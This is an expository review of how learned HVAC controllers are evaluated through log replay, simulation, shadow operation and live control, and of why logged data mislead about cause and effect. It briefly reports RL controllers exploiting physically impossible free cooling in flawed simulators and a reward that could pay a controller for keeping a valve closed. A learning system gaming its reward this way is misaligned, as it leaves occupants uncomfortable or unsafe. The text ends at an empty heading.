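# Offline Evaluation and Live Closed-Loop Deployment of Learned Controllers in Safety-Relevant Building Systems

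## How building controllers work and how they are tested

Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems keep the temperature, humidity and freshness of a building's air within chosen limits. Small computers called controllers run these systems by reading sensors and sending commands to valves, dampers, fans, pumps and compressors. Most controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Over roughly the last two decades, researchers have also developed learned controllers, which fit their rule for choosing actions, or their model of the building, to data. The data usually come from a log, a stored record of sensor readings, commands and energy use from a period when another controller, called the incumbent, was running the building.

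A learned controller can score well on logged data and still perform badly in service. When it controls real equipment, its actions affect the readings it receives next, which does not happen when it is tested on a log. Tests differ in how much of this feedback they reproduce.

### From a room sensor to a valve and back

A fan-coil unit above a hotel room's ceiling cools the room by blowing its air over a coil of pipe. A motorised valve sets how much chilled water flows through the coil. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a learned controller that controls such valves and runs on one small computer per hotel.

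A sensor measures the room temperature. The reading goes to the building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that staff use to monitor and command a building's equipment. Every five minutes a scheduling program fetches the latest readings from the BMS, adds the weather and passes them to the learned controller, which returns a valve position between 0 and 100 per cent. Fixed limits then apply, one of which keeps each command within 10 percentage points of the last command that took effect. The scheduling program writes the new position to the BMS if the unit's status is "live". The BMS sends it to the actuator, the device that carries out the command, in this case the valve's motor. If the valve has opened further, more chilled water enters the coil, the room starts to cool, and some minutes later the sensor reads a little lower. The next cycle uses that reading.

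Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop: the controller's actions change the measurements it receives next. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the simplest model of the room's part in it:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out}-T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{int} + Q_{sun}$$

*T* is the room temperature, *C* the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and *R* the resistance of walls and windows to heat flowing in from outdoors. The three *Q* terms are the heat that the equipment supplies (negative when it cools), the heat from people and appliances, and the heat from the sun. The controller can adjust only the equipment heat, one of the four terms on the right. If a cloud passes just as the cooling valve opens, both cool the room. A large *C* also spreads the effect of a single command over many later readings,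 so a mistake at noon may still affect the temperature in the afternoon.

### Supervisory and direct control

The hotel controller uses direct control, meaning that it sets the valve position itself. In supervisory control, the learned controller instead changes setpoints, which are target values for lower-level control loops. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) gives the usual interval between supervisory decisions as minutes to hours, with the lower-level loops tracking the setpoints in between.

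DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a supervisory controller in live trials on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and recommended twelve values, including water-temperature setpoints and on/off commands for equipment. Each chiller's own control loop then adjusted the chiller to meet its setpoint.

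Supervisory control is more common in real buildings than direct control. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 206 tests, of which 148 adjusted setpoints and 58 drove components directly. Supervisory control leaves the manufacturer's own loops in place, and those loops typically contain logic that protects the equipment, as *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) notes for heat pumps. It is also easier to add to existing machines. However, the new controller can use only the measurements and commands that the built-in controller makes available, as *Designing model predictive control strategies for grid-interactive water heaters* (2024) explains.

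The lower control layers also complicate testing. In the chiller trials, the BMS ran safety checks on each recommendation and could alter it before it reached the equipment. A supervisory controller therefore learns to influence the plant together with its existing controls, and a change to either alters how the building responds.

### How controllers choose a command

Rule-based control uses "if this, then that" rules. In one ventilation system that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the damper was 45 per cent open when carbon dioxide was at or below 750 parts per million (ppm), 70 per cent open between 750 and 900 ppm, and fully open above 900 ppm. When carbon dioxide was falling, the damper moved to the lower setting only once the level was 100 ppm below the threshold, which kept it from switching back and forth. Large plants use long lists of such rules, which govern each piece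 of equipment separately. According to *Model Predictive Control (MPC) for Enhancing Building and HVAC System Energy Efficiency* (2018), generally no layer above these rules optimises the building as a whole.

Proportional-integral (PI) control moves an actuator smoothly. It computes the command *u* from the error *e*, which in a room that needs cooling is the measured temperature minus the setpoint:

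$$u = K_p\left[e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt\right]$$

The proportional part opens the cooling valve further as the room gets warmer. On its own, it leaves the room slightly off target on a hot day, because the valve stays open only while some error remains. When Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues lowered the outdoor temperature by 3 °C in a simulation of a heated room, the room settled a third of a degree off target under proportional control. The integral part adds up past error and keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone, but it can accumulate too much. In their simulation of a heating system shut down overnight with its PI loop still running, the accumulated error held the valve fully open after the morning restart, and the room overshot by more than 6 °C. Switching the loop off along with the plant cut the overshoot to under half a degree. Conventional controllers can therefore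 behave badly too, though their faults are long established and have known remedies.

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building and forecasts of weather and occupancy to plan the sequence of commands with the lowest operating cost that keeps temperatures within limits. It carries out only the first command, then takes new measurements and plans again. For example, it might start cooling a room at two o'clock for a three o'clock meeting, then revise the plan when the sky clouds over. In the field tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, most controllers re-planned every 5 to 60 minutes and looked 2 to 24 hours ahead. MPC counts as learned control when its model is fitted to data.

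Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for a policy that maximises a numerical reward over time. A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn measurements into actions. For the hot hotel room, the state is the set of numbers that describes the current situation: room temperature, humidity, valve position, recent commands, weather and time of day. The action is the next valve position. The reward in Ali and colleagues' controller is mostly a sum of penalties. One starts when the temperature is half a degree from target and reaches its maximum at two degrees. Others apply to energy use above a threshold, valve movement and how far the valve is open. Future rewards are multiplied by 0.98 for each five-minute step, so a reward an hour away counts for about 78 per cent of its full value.

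Designers must choose the reward formula carefully, since a learning algorithm will maximise whatever they give it. Ali and colleagues chose not to add a bonus for energy use below the threshold. With such a bonus, the controller would earn reward for keeping the valve closed while the room grew hotter.

### Training and evaluating offline

Offline training means fitting a policy or a model without commanding the real building. Offline evaluation means testing a controller under the same restriction. Both can use the same log and are easy to confuse, but a good score on the data used to train a controller is weak evidence that it works well. Ali and colleagues separate the two in the newer version of their system. One program updates the policy each night from recorded readings and commands, and another scores the candidate policy on data from Sundays held back from training before any replacement.

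Nearly everyone who deploys an RL controller in a building trains it offline first. An untrained controller would start by trying poor actions that could damage real machinery, and it might need a long time to improve. Khabbazi and colleagues found that every RL field paper in their review had pre-trained the controller in a simulator. In practice, these projects needed a model of the building, even though RL is known for not requiring one. The simulator may be based on physics, or it may be a surrogate model, which is fitted to logged data and used in place of the building.

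Luo and colleagues instead trained neural networks directly on the facility's records, which yielded about 10,000 examples a month, to predict energy use and the risk of breaking operating limits. They retrained the networks every day, including on data from the controller's own live operation, so an offline score applies only to one day's version of the controller.

### Four tests and two questions

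In log replay, the controller receives recorded measurements that its actions cannot change. In simulation, it controls a model of the building. In shadow operation, it runs on live data, and its commands are stored but not carried out. In live control, its commands operate the building's equipment.

| Test | Do the data come from the real building now? | Do the controller's actions change what happens next? |
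|---|---|---|
| Log replay | No: real building, earlier date | No |
| Simulation | No: a model generates them | Yes, but only in the model |
| Shadow operation | Yes | No: the incumbent still commands the equipment |
| Live control | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the log shows a room at 26.0 °C, a valve that the incumbent controller had set to 40 per cent, and a reading of 25.8 °C five minutes later. In replay, the next reading is 25.8 °C whether the new controller commands 80 per cent or zero. Replay can therefore show which commands the controller would issue, how far they depart from the incumbent's and whether the software handles a missing sensor, but not the temperature those commands would have produced. This limit does not apply to a program that only forecasts temperature, because forecasts that play no part in control cannot affect the next reading. Ali and colleagues replayed eighteen months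 of hotel data through such a program and could fairly compare each forecast with the reading that followed.

Simulation closes the loop, because when the controller opens a simulated valve, the simulated room cools and the controller must respond to the new temperature. But the room's response is calculated from equations, and a controller in training will learn whatever behavior those equations reward. Zhao and colleagues trained RL controllers on models of cooling plants and report that the controllers quickly found and exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling. Energy use alone would have hidden these modeling errors, which came to light once the researchers also reported each controller's unmet cooling demand and supply temperature.

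Shadow operation can reveal problems with a building's data and meters, but it doesn't show how a controller would affect the building. Ali and colleagues have run their controller in shadow on 104 units in one hotel since September 2026, and the live data soon differed from the log. Fans were off in 23 per cent of the fan-coil readings, whereas the exported records had shown them as always on. An energy meter was awaiting repair, so energy use could not yet be compared. The existing controls produced every room temperature in the trial, and the controller's advice had no effect on them. The researchers therefore claim no comfort or energy results for the controller.

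Passing both a simulator test and a shadow trial does not replace a live test. The simulated responses may be wrong, especially in conditions the incumbent controller never created. The shadow trial cannot correct those errors because the incumbent still runs the building, so the conditions never occur. Only live control shows how the real building responds to the new controller's actions.

### What makes a system safety-relevant, and how much live evidence exists

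A building system is safety-relevant when bad control of it can harm people or equipment. Examples are heating in an occupied home in winter, cooling in a server room, and ventilation in a crowded or enclosed space. A stuck valve that is only a nuisance in a hotel lobby can be dangerous in a clinic, and one of the two buildings in the chiller trials housed a clinic. Bad control can also damage equipment without causing any discomfort that would alert occupants. For example, a boiler burner that switches on and off too often wears out early. Some quantities also have official limits. The rule-based ventilation system with the stepped damper let carbon dioxide reach 1,046 ppm, briefly above the Danish Working Environment Authority's threshold of 1,000 ppm. A monthly average is a poor measure of safety for such systems because it can hide a single night without heat, which can be enough to cause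 harm.

Live tests are a small part of the research. Khabbazi and colleagues searched the literature on MPC and RL for heating and cooling, going back to 1997 for MPC and 2003 for RL, and found 2,892 relevant papers. Only 4 per cent were field studies, which they attribute to cost, time and the difficulty of getting data access and control authority in real buildings. Their count excludes technical reports and white papers, so it misses trials that companies described only in that form, but it also includes 45 laboratory tests in its total of 206. RL accounts for 23 of the 206 tests, three of them in residential buildings.

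## What a log can show about cause and effect

Live tests are scarce, so designers of learned controllers mostly rely on logs to find out how a building responds. A log may hold years of valve positions and temperatures, but inferring the valve's effect from them is not straightforward because the incumbent controller chose those positions in response to the temperature. It opens the cooling valve because the room is hot, so an open valve is correlated with a hot room in the log.

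### A room where the valve seems to do nothing

Let *x* be the temperature error, the number of degrees by which a room is above its setpoint, and let *u* be the opening of the cooling valve in per cent. From one control step to the next, the error follows

$$x_{next} = 0.9x - 0.02u + 0.3$$

Nine-tenths of the present error carries over, each percentage point of valve opening takes off 0.02 °C, and people, sun and warm outdoor air add 0.3 °C. The incumbent is a proportional controller that opens the valve by 20 per cent for every degree of error, so *u* = 20*x*. Substituting this gives

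$$x_{next} = 0.9x - 0.02(20x) + 0.3 = 0.5x + 0.3$$

Suppose someone proposes *x*(next) = 0.5*x* + 0.3 as a model of the room itself, in which the valve has no effect. This rival model fits every row of the log exactly as well as the true model. Under the incumbent, both predict that the error settles at 0.6 °C, with the valve 12 per cent open. Their predictions differ only for commands that the incumbent never gave. If the valve stays closed, the rival still predicts 0.6 °C, but the real room follows 0.9*x* + 0.3 and settles at 3.0 °C. A controller that planned with the rival would close the valve to save energy, because the rival predicts no loss of comfort.

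Many other models also fit the log. If *a* is the share of the error that carries over and *b* is the effect of one point of valve opening, any pair with *a* + 20*b* = 0.5 fits. One such pair is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = +0.01, which would mean that opening the cooling valve warms the room. A longer log or more disturbances would not rule out any of these pairs, because when a visitor comes in or a cloud passes, *u* still changes by exactly 20 times as much as *x*.

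A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example of two parameters that are identifiable from open-loop data, in which the commands do not depend on the measurements, but not from closed-loop data. Prior knowledge of the system and its controller can help, as can varying the inputs independently. For buildings, *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) states the formal requirement that any two different models be distinguishable from the data.

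Most real incumbents are more complex than *u* = 20*x*, which helps somewhat. According to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which deals with electrical loads, accurate identification generally needs feedback of sufficiently high order, which roughly means that the command depends on more than the latest reading. A PI controller has some of this complexity. Its integral term can put the valve at different positions for the same room temperature, so the one-step rival no longer fits. But a neural network that receives the past day's temperatures can reproduce the integral from them, and can then fit the log without using the valve position, as the rival did.

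Unrecorded heat makes the problem worse. Suppose that the room gains 0.5 °C per step on sunny afternoons and 0.3 °C on cloudy ones. It settles at an error of 1.0 °C with the valve 20 per cent open in sun, and at 0.6 °C with the valve 12 per cent open under cloud. An analyst who compares the two afternoons without a record of the sun will conclude that each extra percentage point of valve opening warms the room by 0.05 °C. The sun affects both the valve and the temperature, and the analyst mistakes the resulting correlation for an effect of one on the other, an error statisticians call confounding.

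### What breaks the tie, and what it costs

The log is informative when the valve moves for some reason other than the room's temperature. Suppose the error is 0.6 °C and a test program sets the valve to 22 per cent instead of 12. After one step the error falls to 0.4 °C, whereas the rival predicts 0.6 °C. A gap of 0.2 °C could be sensor error, but if the program holds the valve at 22 per cent for three steps, the gap exceeds 0.5 °C. If it holds the valve there indefinitely, the room ends up 1.4 °C too cold.

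Real buildings respond slowly, so such tests take time and people notice them. *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation* (2016) describes a test that deliberately varied the airflow on one floor of a commercial building. Starting at eight in the morning, the test gave one zone maximum air for two hours, its neighbours the minimum and the remaining zones random amounts, and then moved on to the next of six zones. It ran at weekends, when few people were in and the operators would tolerate uncomfortable temperatures. However, a model fitted to data from a nearly empty floor has little information about the heat that people bring. *Self-Excitation* (2015) adds that deliberate variation uses energy, may disturb occupants and can damage equipment or wear it out sooner.

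Deliberately varying the heating can make a log much more useful for learning the heating's effect, at least in simulation. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks of the same type, each on a different simulated year of one heated building. In the first year a PI controller held the room near 22 °C. In the second the heating ramped repeatedly between off and full power. They then tested whether each network could predict the direction of temperature change over the next 15 minutes, using a range of starting room temperatures and heating levels on a February night. The network trained on the PI log was right in 76 per cent of cases, and the one trained on the ramps in 96 per cent. A third network, trained on many buildings under ordinary control, was right in 54 per cent, so adding buildings did not make up for the lack of variation. The test covers one building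 and mostly one night, and Koch and colleagues note that occupants often rule out such manipulation in real buildings.

Setpoint changes are a gentler source of variation. If the staff raise the setpoint by one degree and *x* is still measured from the old setpoint, the incumbent responds to *x* − 1 and the room settles 1.4 °C above the old setpoint, while the rival still predicts 0.6 °C. Many logs already contain such changes. But if the setpoint rises every evening at six, just as the occupants leave and the sun goes down, the analyst must separate three causes instead of two. Overnight shutdowns have the same weakness.

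Physical knowledge can narrow the range of possible models without disturbing anyone. Opening a chilled-water valve cools a room, so *b* must be negative, which rules out both the rival and the model with the warming valve. It must also be above −0.025, because beyond that *a* would exceed 1 and the room would heat up without limit when the valve closed. Within this range, the predicted error with a closed valve can be anything above 0.6 °C. To determine the size of the effect, the engineer needs another number from outside the log, such as *a*, the share of the error that carries over with the valve closed. Any mistake in that number will make the answer wrong too. An engineer who assumes 0.8 instead of the true 0.9 will get a valve effect of −0.015 and predict an error of 1.5 °C with the valve closed, half the real figure.

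Varying the commands also conflicts with a common safeguard in learning from logs, which is to keep the new controller's commands close to the incumbent's. The safeguard makes sense because the log contains little information about other commands, but a controller that stays close produces a log much like the old one. If a new controller opens the valve by 22 per cent per degree instead of 20, the room settles at 0.56 °C instead of 0.60 °C, a difference few room sensors would detect. Adding a constant five points to the incumbent's command would be more informative, since the room would then settle at 0.40 °C. Small departures can thus be useful if they last long enough and do not depend on the temperature.

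### Neural networks with a fixed sign

In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) studied a real apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, with more than three years of records. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information along a sequence, to forecast a bedroom's temperature. The LSTM fitted its training data well but predicted a warmer bedroom with the cooling on than with the heating on.

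Their remedy, the physically consistent neural network, computes the temperature as the sum of two parts, *T* = *D* + *E*. A neural network produces *D* from sunshine and the time of day and never receives the heating or cooling power. The second part follows a simple heat balance:

$$E_{k+1} = E_k + aP_k - b(T_k - T^{out}_k) - c(T_k - T^{neigh}_k)$$

*P* is the power supplied to the room, negative for cooling, and the last two terms are the heat lost to the outdoors and to the neighbouring room. (The letters *a* and *b* have new meanings here, and the cooling case uses a separate coefficient in place of *a*.) From this equation Di Natale and colleagues derive the effect of one extra unit of power on the temperature *j* steps later:

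$$a(1-b-c)^{j-1}$$

If *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and *b* + *c* is below 1, the effect is positive whatever the training data. It also fades with time, as the effect of a single valve command does for the room in the worked example.

The constraint did not spoil the forecasts. On held-out data, three of these networks had a lower average error than three LSTMs, although the LSTMs had fitted the training data better. Compared with a simple physical model, the best of the new networks was worse one hour ahead (an average error of 0.31 °C against 0.19 °C) but much better three days ahead (0.88 °C against 1.48 °C). These figures all concern commands that the apartment had received. To examine other commands, the researchers removed half or all of the recorded heating and checked that the predicted temperature fell. They had no measurements to compare with these predictions, because nobody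 had run the apartment that way.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Di Natale and colleagues chose starting values by rules of thumb, for example that full heating power warms the room by 1 °C in two hours. Training moved the values only slowly away from these guesses, the final values could vary with the random seed, and unrealistic starting values could spoil the result. The worked example of the room suggests that this happens because many pairs of values can fit a log about equally well, so the starting guess helps determine which pair training produces. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) extends the design to several connected rooms and reports accuracy 17 to 35 per cent better than other physically consistent methods.

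### Models built for untried commands

A counterfactual model estimates what would have happened under a different command. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) builds one from two parts. A large forecasting network, pretrained on unrelated time series and left unchanged, predicts how the temperature would drift without heating or cooling. A small model with 195 adjustable numbers adds the effect of the equipment, and the sign of that effect is fixed in advance.

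Wang describes two ways to estimate that effect despite the incumbent's feedback. The first fits a model of the room's passive behaviour to records from times when the equipment was off, then attributes to the equipment whatever the fit leaves unexplained at other times. The second uses probe days, which are pairs of runs with the same weather and occupancy but different commands. Subtracting one run from the other removes the effects of everything the two share, including sunlight.

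Wang ran a building simulator twice with identical weather, shifting the setpoint by one to three degrees in the second run. In the Chicago heating tests, a conventional physics-based model fitted to the log gave the best forecasts when the commands were unchanged, with a typical error of 0.76 °C. But its error in predicting the effect of the setpoint shift was 1.36 °C, compared with 0.75 °C for Wang's model. In the Phoenix cooling tests, the conventional model predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 1 per cent of the time.

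In Phoenix, the conventional model must have predicted that cooling has almost no effect on room temperature, because its error on the effect was 0.640 °C, the same as that of a forecaster that ignores the commands. The fitted model was therefore close to the rival model in which the valve does nothing. Wang instead reads the result as a prediction that cooling warms the room. The conventional model was also the worst forecaster in Phoenix, so Chicago is better evidence that a model can forecast well and still get the effect wrong.

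Wang's own model got the direction right in 95 per cent of the cooling steps and 85 per cent of the heating steps. A version without the fixed-sign constraint did about as well on direction, so the constraint cannot account for most of the improvement, though it did reduce the error in Phoenix from 0.33 °C to 0.25 °C. Wang estimates that one to three days of probing are needed, but that figure is hard to apply to a real building, where no two days are the same. The study used real homes only to test ordinary forecasts.

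A heat pump does not affect the weather or the price of electricity, so the surrogate model in *Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) predicts only the room temperature and replays the recorded weather and prices when it tries out different commands. Replaying recorded data would fail for anything that responds to the room, such as people opening windows when it gets too warm.

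Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues checked the surrogate against BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. They started both from the same conditions and ran them for a day under commands that were absent from the training data. Errors were roughly nine to eleven times as large as under the logged commands. One average error rose from 0.08 °C to 0.90 °C and the other from 0.19 °C to 1.66 °C, with very wide variation between runs. (The paper appears to have swapped the labels of its two error measures, since it gives a root-mean-square error smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible.) They consider the surrogate good enough for training, and controllers trained with it for five weeks outperformed controllers trained for fifty weeks without one. However, the controllers both practised and were scored in BOPTEST, and they returned to that simulated building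 every week during training, which could correct the surrogate's errors.

In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a model on an easier task, predicting what will happen if the last command stays in force. They collect training data by holding commands constant for several steps, so the data record the outcome directly. A separate network, trained by trial and error in a simulator, then learns how much better or worse each alternative command would be. In a simulated office, the resulting controller used 11.2 per cent less energy than the best competing method. They leave field trials to future work. An ordinary log would not supply this training data, because the existing controller rarely keeps valve settings constant for long.

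### The hotel surrogate

In a project covering two hotels, Ali and colleagues trained a controller on a surrogate built from an ordinary log. They had no physics-based simulator and no permission to experiment with the valves. The first hotel has nine air-handling units, four fresh-air units and about 200 fan-coil units, with records from September 2024 onwards. The second has 545 rooms and 125 units.

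They therefore built a lookup model for each unit. Given a room's state and a proposed valve position, the model found the seven most similar moments in the log and predicted the temperature change from what followed them. This works well when the log contains similar moments, but the log has few matches for a proposal to close the valve in a hot room, because the incumbent controller opened the valve whenever a room was hot. On some units, the model reproduced this association between open valves and hot rooms instead of the valve's cooling effect. On most, the valve position had no effect on the predicted temperature change.

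The lookup model also got energy use wrong. In the original records, valve opening and energy use rose together, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.97. Under the lookup model, they moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units, with a correlation of −0.19. The model lost the relationship in the raw log because its energy figures followed the recorded history whatever the controller did with the valve. A controller trained on such a unit could earn reward for saving energy by opening the valve.

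A series of training runs for the second hotel revealed these faults. In the first run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulated room did not respond to the commands. In another, the room was more than two degrees from target between 11 and 51 per cent of the time. The comfort penalty stays constant beyond two degrees, so it gave the controller no signal there about which way to improve.

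In a later run, the value estimate, the controller's prediction of its total future reward, fell to −34,000. The project discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.98 per step, so a constant reward adds up to 50 times its one-step value. A total of −34,000 would therefore require a reward of −680 at every step, but the comfort penalty cannot go below −1. The network had extrapolated to commands far from any in the log, so the log had no data to correct the estimate.

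Ali and colleagues repaired these faults one at a time. They added simple physical rules to individual units, and each addition had to pass a test before use. Forcing energy use to rise with valve opening corrected the direction of the effect and cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth of its earlier value. To stop the runaway value estimate, they limited the quantity the policy was maximising and changed the weight of the term that rewards imitating the log by a factor of about a hundred. The next run met the targets they had set in advance.

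They dropped the surrogate anyway. It still modelled cause and effect unreliably, and its reliability differed from unit to unit. Every remedy that worked had pulled the policy back towards the recorded data, where a simulator is least needed. The surrogate also could not be used to predict how well a controller would perform in the hotel. In an earlier run for one unit at the first hotel, comfort violations fell from 57.4 to 42.3 per cent with 90.2 per cent of the historical energy use, but the team treats those figures as applying only to the simulation. There were also practical objections. The lookup tables took almost two minutes to rebuild at every start, each site needed its own training on a powerful remote computer, and the finished policy could not adapt.

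The second version of the controller learns directly from the log and updates its policy each night. When the team replayed sixty days of data through an early form of it, the policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the incumbent's commands, so the problem persisted without the simulator. The team then added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the new policy's command and the installed policy's command.

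Ali and colleagues call the recorded data the one teacher that is always correct about causality, which is true only for the commands the valves actually received. The log of the worked room, for example, is true in every row but still fits a model in which the valve does nothing. While the controller stays in shadow, each night's new records still come from the existing control loops.

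## Why low prediction error does not ensure good control

A model that is wrong about the valve can still predict the logged data well, so low prediction error does not ensure good control. An offline score averages a model's errors over the situations in the log. A new controller gives different commands, so the building enters situations that are rare in the log or absent from it. If the controller searches for the command with the best predicted outcome, it tends to pick commands whose outcomes are worse than the model predicts. The model with the lower error may therefore produce the worse controller. The strength of these effects depends on the building and the controller.

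### A forecast that ignores the valve

In the earlier example of a cooled room, the temperature error follows *x*(next) = 0.9*x* − 0.02*u* + 0.3 and settles at 0.6 °C under the incumbent's rule *u* = 20*x*. Each step lasts five minutes, and ten times a day a burst of heat, such as from a group of visitors, raises the temperature by 0.4 °C in one step. The simplest forecast is that the temperature will not change, which is exactly right while the room is settled. This forecast is wrong by 0.4 °C when a burst arrives, then by 0.2 °C, 0.1 °C and so on as the room recovers, for a total of 0.8 °C per burst. Its average error over the day's 288 steps is 0.03 °C. Even a perfect model of the room cannot predict the bursts, so its average error is 0.01 °C.

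Few room sensors could detect that difference. But the no-change forecast is the same for every valve position, so a controller that planned with it would close the valve.

Forecasting over longer periods is a harder test. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* warns that a model with a small fitting error may still predict poorly several hours ahead, the range a planning controller needs. The no-change forecast fails at that range on any day when the temperature changes much. However, the rival model in which the valve has no effect predicts as accurately at that range as the true model.

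### Small errors that add up

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the log and those the new controller meets or creates. A heatwave can cause it under any controller. A controller can also cause it by itself, for example by closing the valve until the room reaches a temperature that is not in the log. That shift is small if the new commands stay close to the old ones.

Distribution shift can make the same model error much more harmful. Suppose a model has the right valve effect but predicts each next temperature 0.05 °C too high. When the model runs forward on its own predictions, part of each error carries over to the next step. If that part is *ρ*, the total error *E* settles at

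$$E = \frac{0.05}{1-\rho}$$

The one-step error is 0.05 °C both under the incumbent and with the valve closed. Under the incumbent, *ρ* is 0.5 because the valve responds to any excess heat, and the error settles at 0.1 °C. With the valve closed, *ρ* is 0.9, and the error reaches 0.36 °C within the first hour and settles at 0.5 °C. If the bias had the opposite sign, the model would predict that the room settles at 2.5 °C with the valve closed, when it actually settles at 3.0 °C. A controller required to stay below 2.8 °C would then leave the valve closed and break the limit.

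Designers can catch this kind of error offline by feeding the recorded valve positions to the model and letting it run for hours without correcting its temperature. The recorded positions do not respond to the model's errors, so the error again grows towards 0.5 °C. Simulating the incumbent controller together with the model would hide most of the error.

### Copying the incumbent

The best-known mathematical result on accumulating error concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy the actions of an expert. In a building, the expert could be the incumbent controller. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's extra cost may grow with the square of the time it runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

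$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps, *π* is the copy, *π*\* is the expert, and each step costs at most 1. The error rate *ε* is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. At each of the *T* steps, the copy has about an *ε* chance of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in unfamiliar situations, where the log does not guarantee how it will behave, and it may incur the maximum cost at every remaining step.

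An on/off controller trained to copy an expert might decide every five minutes and disagree with the expert once in a thousand decisions. Over a day, *T* is 288 and the bound allows up to 83 bad steps, or almost seven hours. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected total would be under two minutes. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach quadratic growth. A chiller that trips after a wrong command and stays off until someone resets it would behave this way.

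In most rooms, a single mistake does less harm. If the valve is five points too far closed for one step, the room becomes 0.1 °C too warm. The incumbent controller then halves that excess at every step. Even with the valve held still, the excess shrinks by a tenth per step as heat leaks away. Ross and colleagues prove that if any single mistake adds at most *c* to the expert's later cost, the total extra cost over *T* steps is at most *cTε*, which grows linearly with *T*. However, *ε* here is the error rate in the situations that the copy itself visits, which designers cannot measure from the expert's log. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) links the two cases by showing that the amount of training data needed depends less on the length of the task when the expert's closed loop pulls different trajectories together more strongly.

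Stability does not give complete protection, however. The bounds count disagreements, which suits on/off decisions, but a copied valve position nearly always differs slightly from the original. For such continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's error in operation can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when disturbances die away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control. In their proof, two different systems are consistent with the data, and each has an expert that would destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic copy cannot imitate well and also be safe for both systems.

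The result covers offline RL as well as plain copying. Simchowitz and colleagues built the systems for the proof, so the proof is not evidence of how often buildings behave this way. They also prove that plain copying avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough, but data from a room held near one temperature by the same rule for years have little spread. A stable room can also still settle at an unsafe temperature, as the room with the closed valve does.

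Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the learned copy of the expert, records the action the expert would have taken in each situation the copy reached, and adds these actions to the training data. In a building, the expert is often a known formula, so its actions are easy to compute. Generating the situations is harder, because the copy has to run either the building or a simulator.

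In *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation for Deployable Multi-Objective HVAC Control*, Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested copies of an RL controller in a simulated office. The best copy reached 99.8 per cent imitation accuracy. With a fixed occupancy schedule, it still exceeded the comfort limit in 72 per cent of time steps in the cold climate of Edmonton, compared with 46 per cent in Phoenix. Accumulated copying error may account for little of this discomfort, because the original controller also exceeded the limit at times and its results in Edmonton are not reported. Whatever the cause, the discomfort was not apparent from the imitation accuracy.

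### Searching a flawed model

A controller that plans with a model adds another source of error by choosing among the model's predictions. Suppose that twenty plans for heating a building overnight would each cost €10, and that the model's estimate for each is independently €1 too high or €1 too low with equal probability. The errors average about zero, but the controller chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, so in all but about one case in a million it picks a €10 plan estimated at €9. In a real model, errors for similar plans tend to be alike, so the model may underestimate the cost of a whole range of commands. Logged data corrects such errors where it is available, so they persist mainly among commands that the incumbent controller seldom or never gave. The RL controllers that found impossible free cooling in Zhao and colleagues' simulated plants had searched their models in this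 way.

Some prediction errors do not affect control. If the model overstated the cost of every plan by €5, its prediction score would be poor, but the planner would still choose correctly. Control depends on how the model ranks the available commands, which average prediction error does not measure.

*Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022) notes that prediction errors compound quickly and that model predictive control (MPC) limits the danger by carrying out only the first action of each plan. Each new measurement removes the accumulated temperature error, but it doesn't correct the model's error about the valve's effect unless the model is also updated. Suppose MPC uses the rival model and the room has reached 3.0 °C because the valve is closed. The model predicts 1.8 °C at the next step and an eventual return to 0.6 °C without cooling, so the controller leaves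 the valve closed. Five minutes later the room is still at 3.0 °C, and the controller makes the same plan again.

### Does lower error mean better control in practice?

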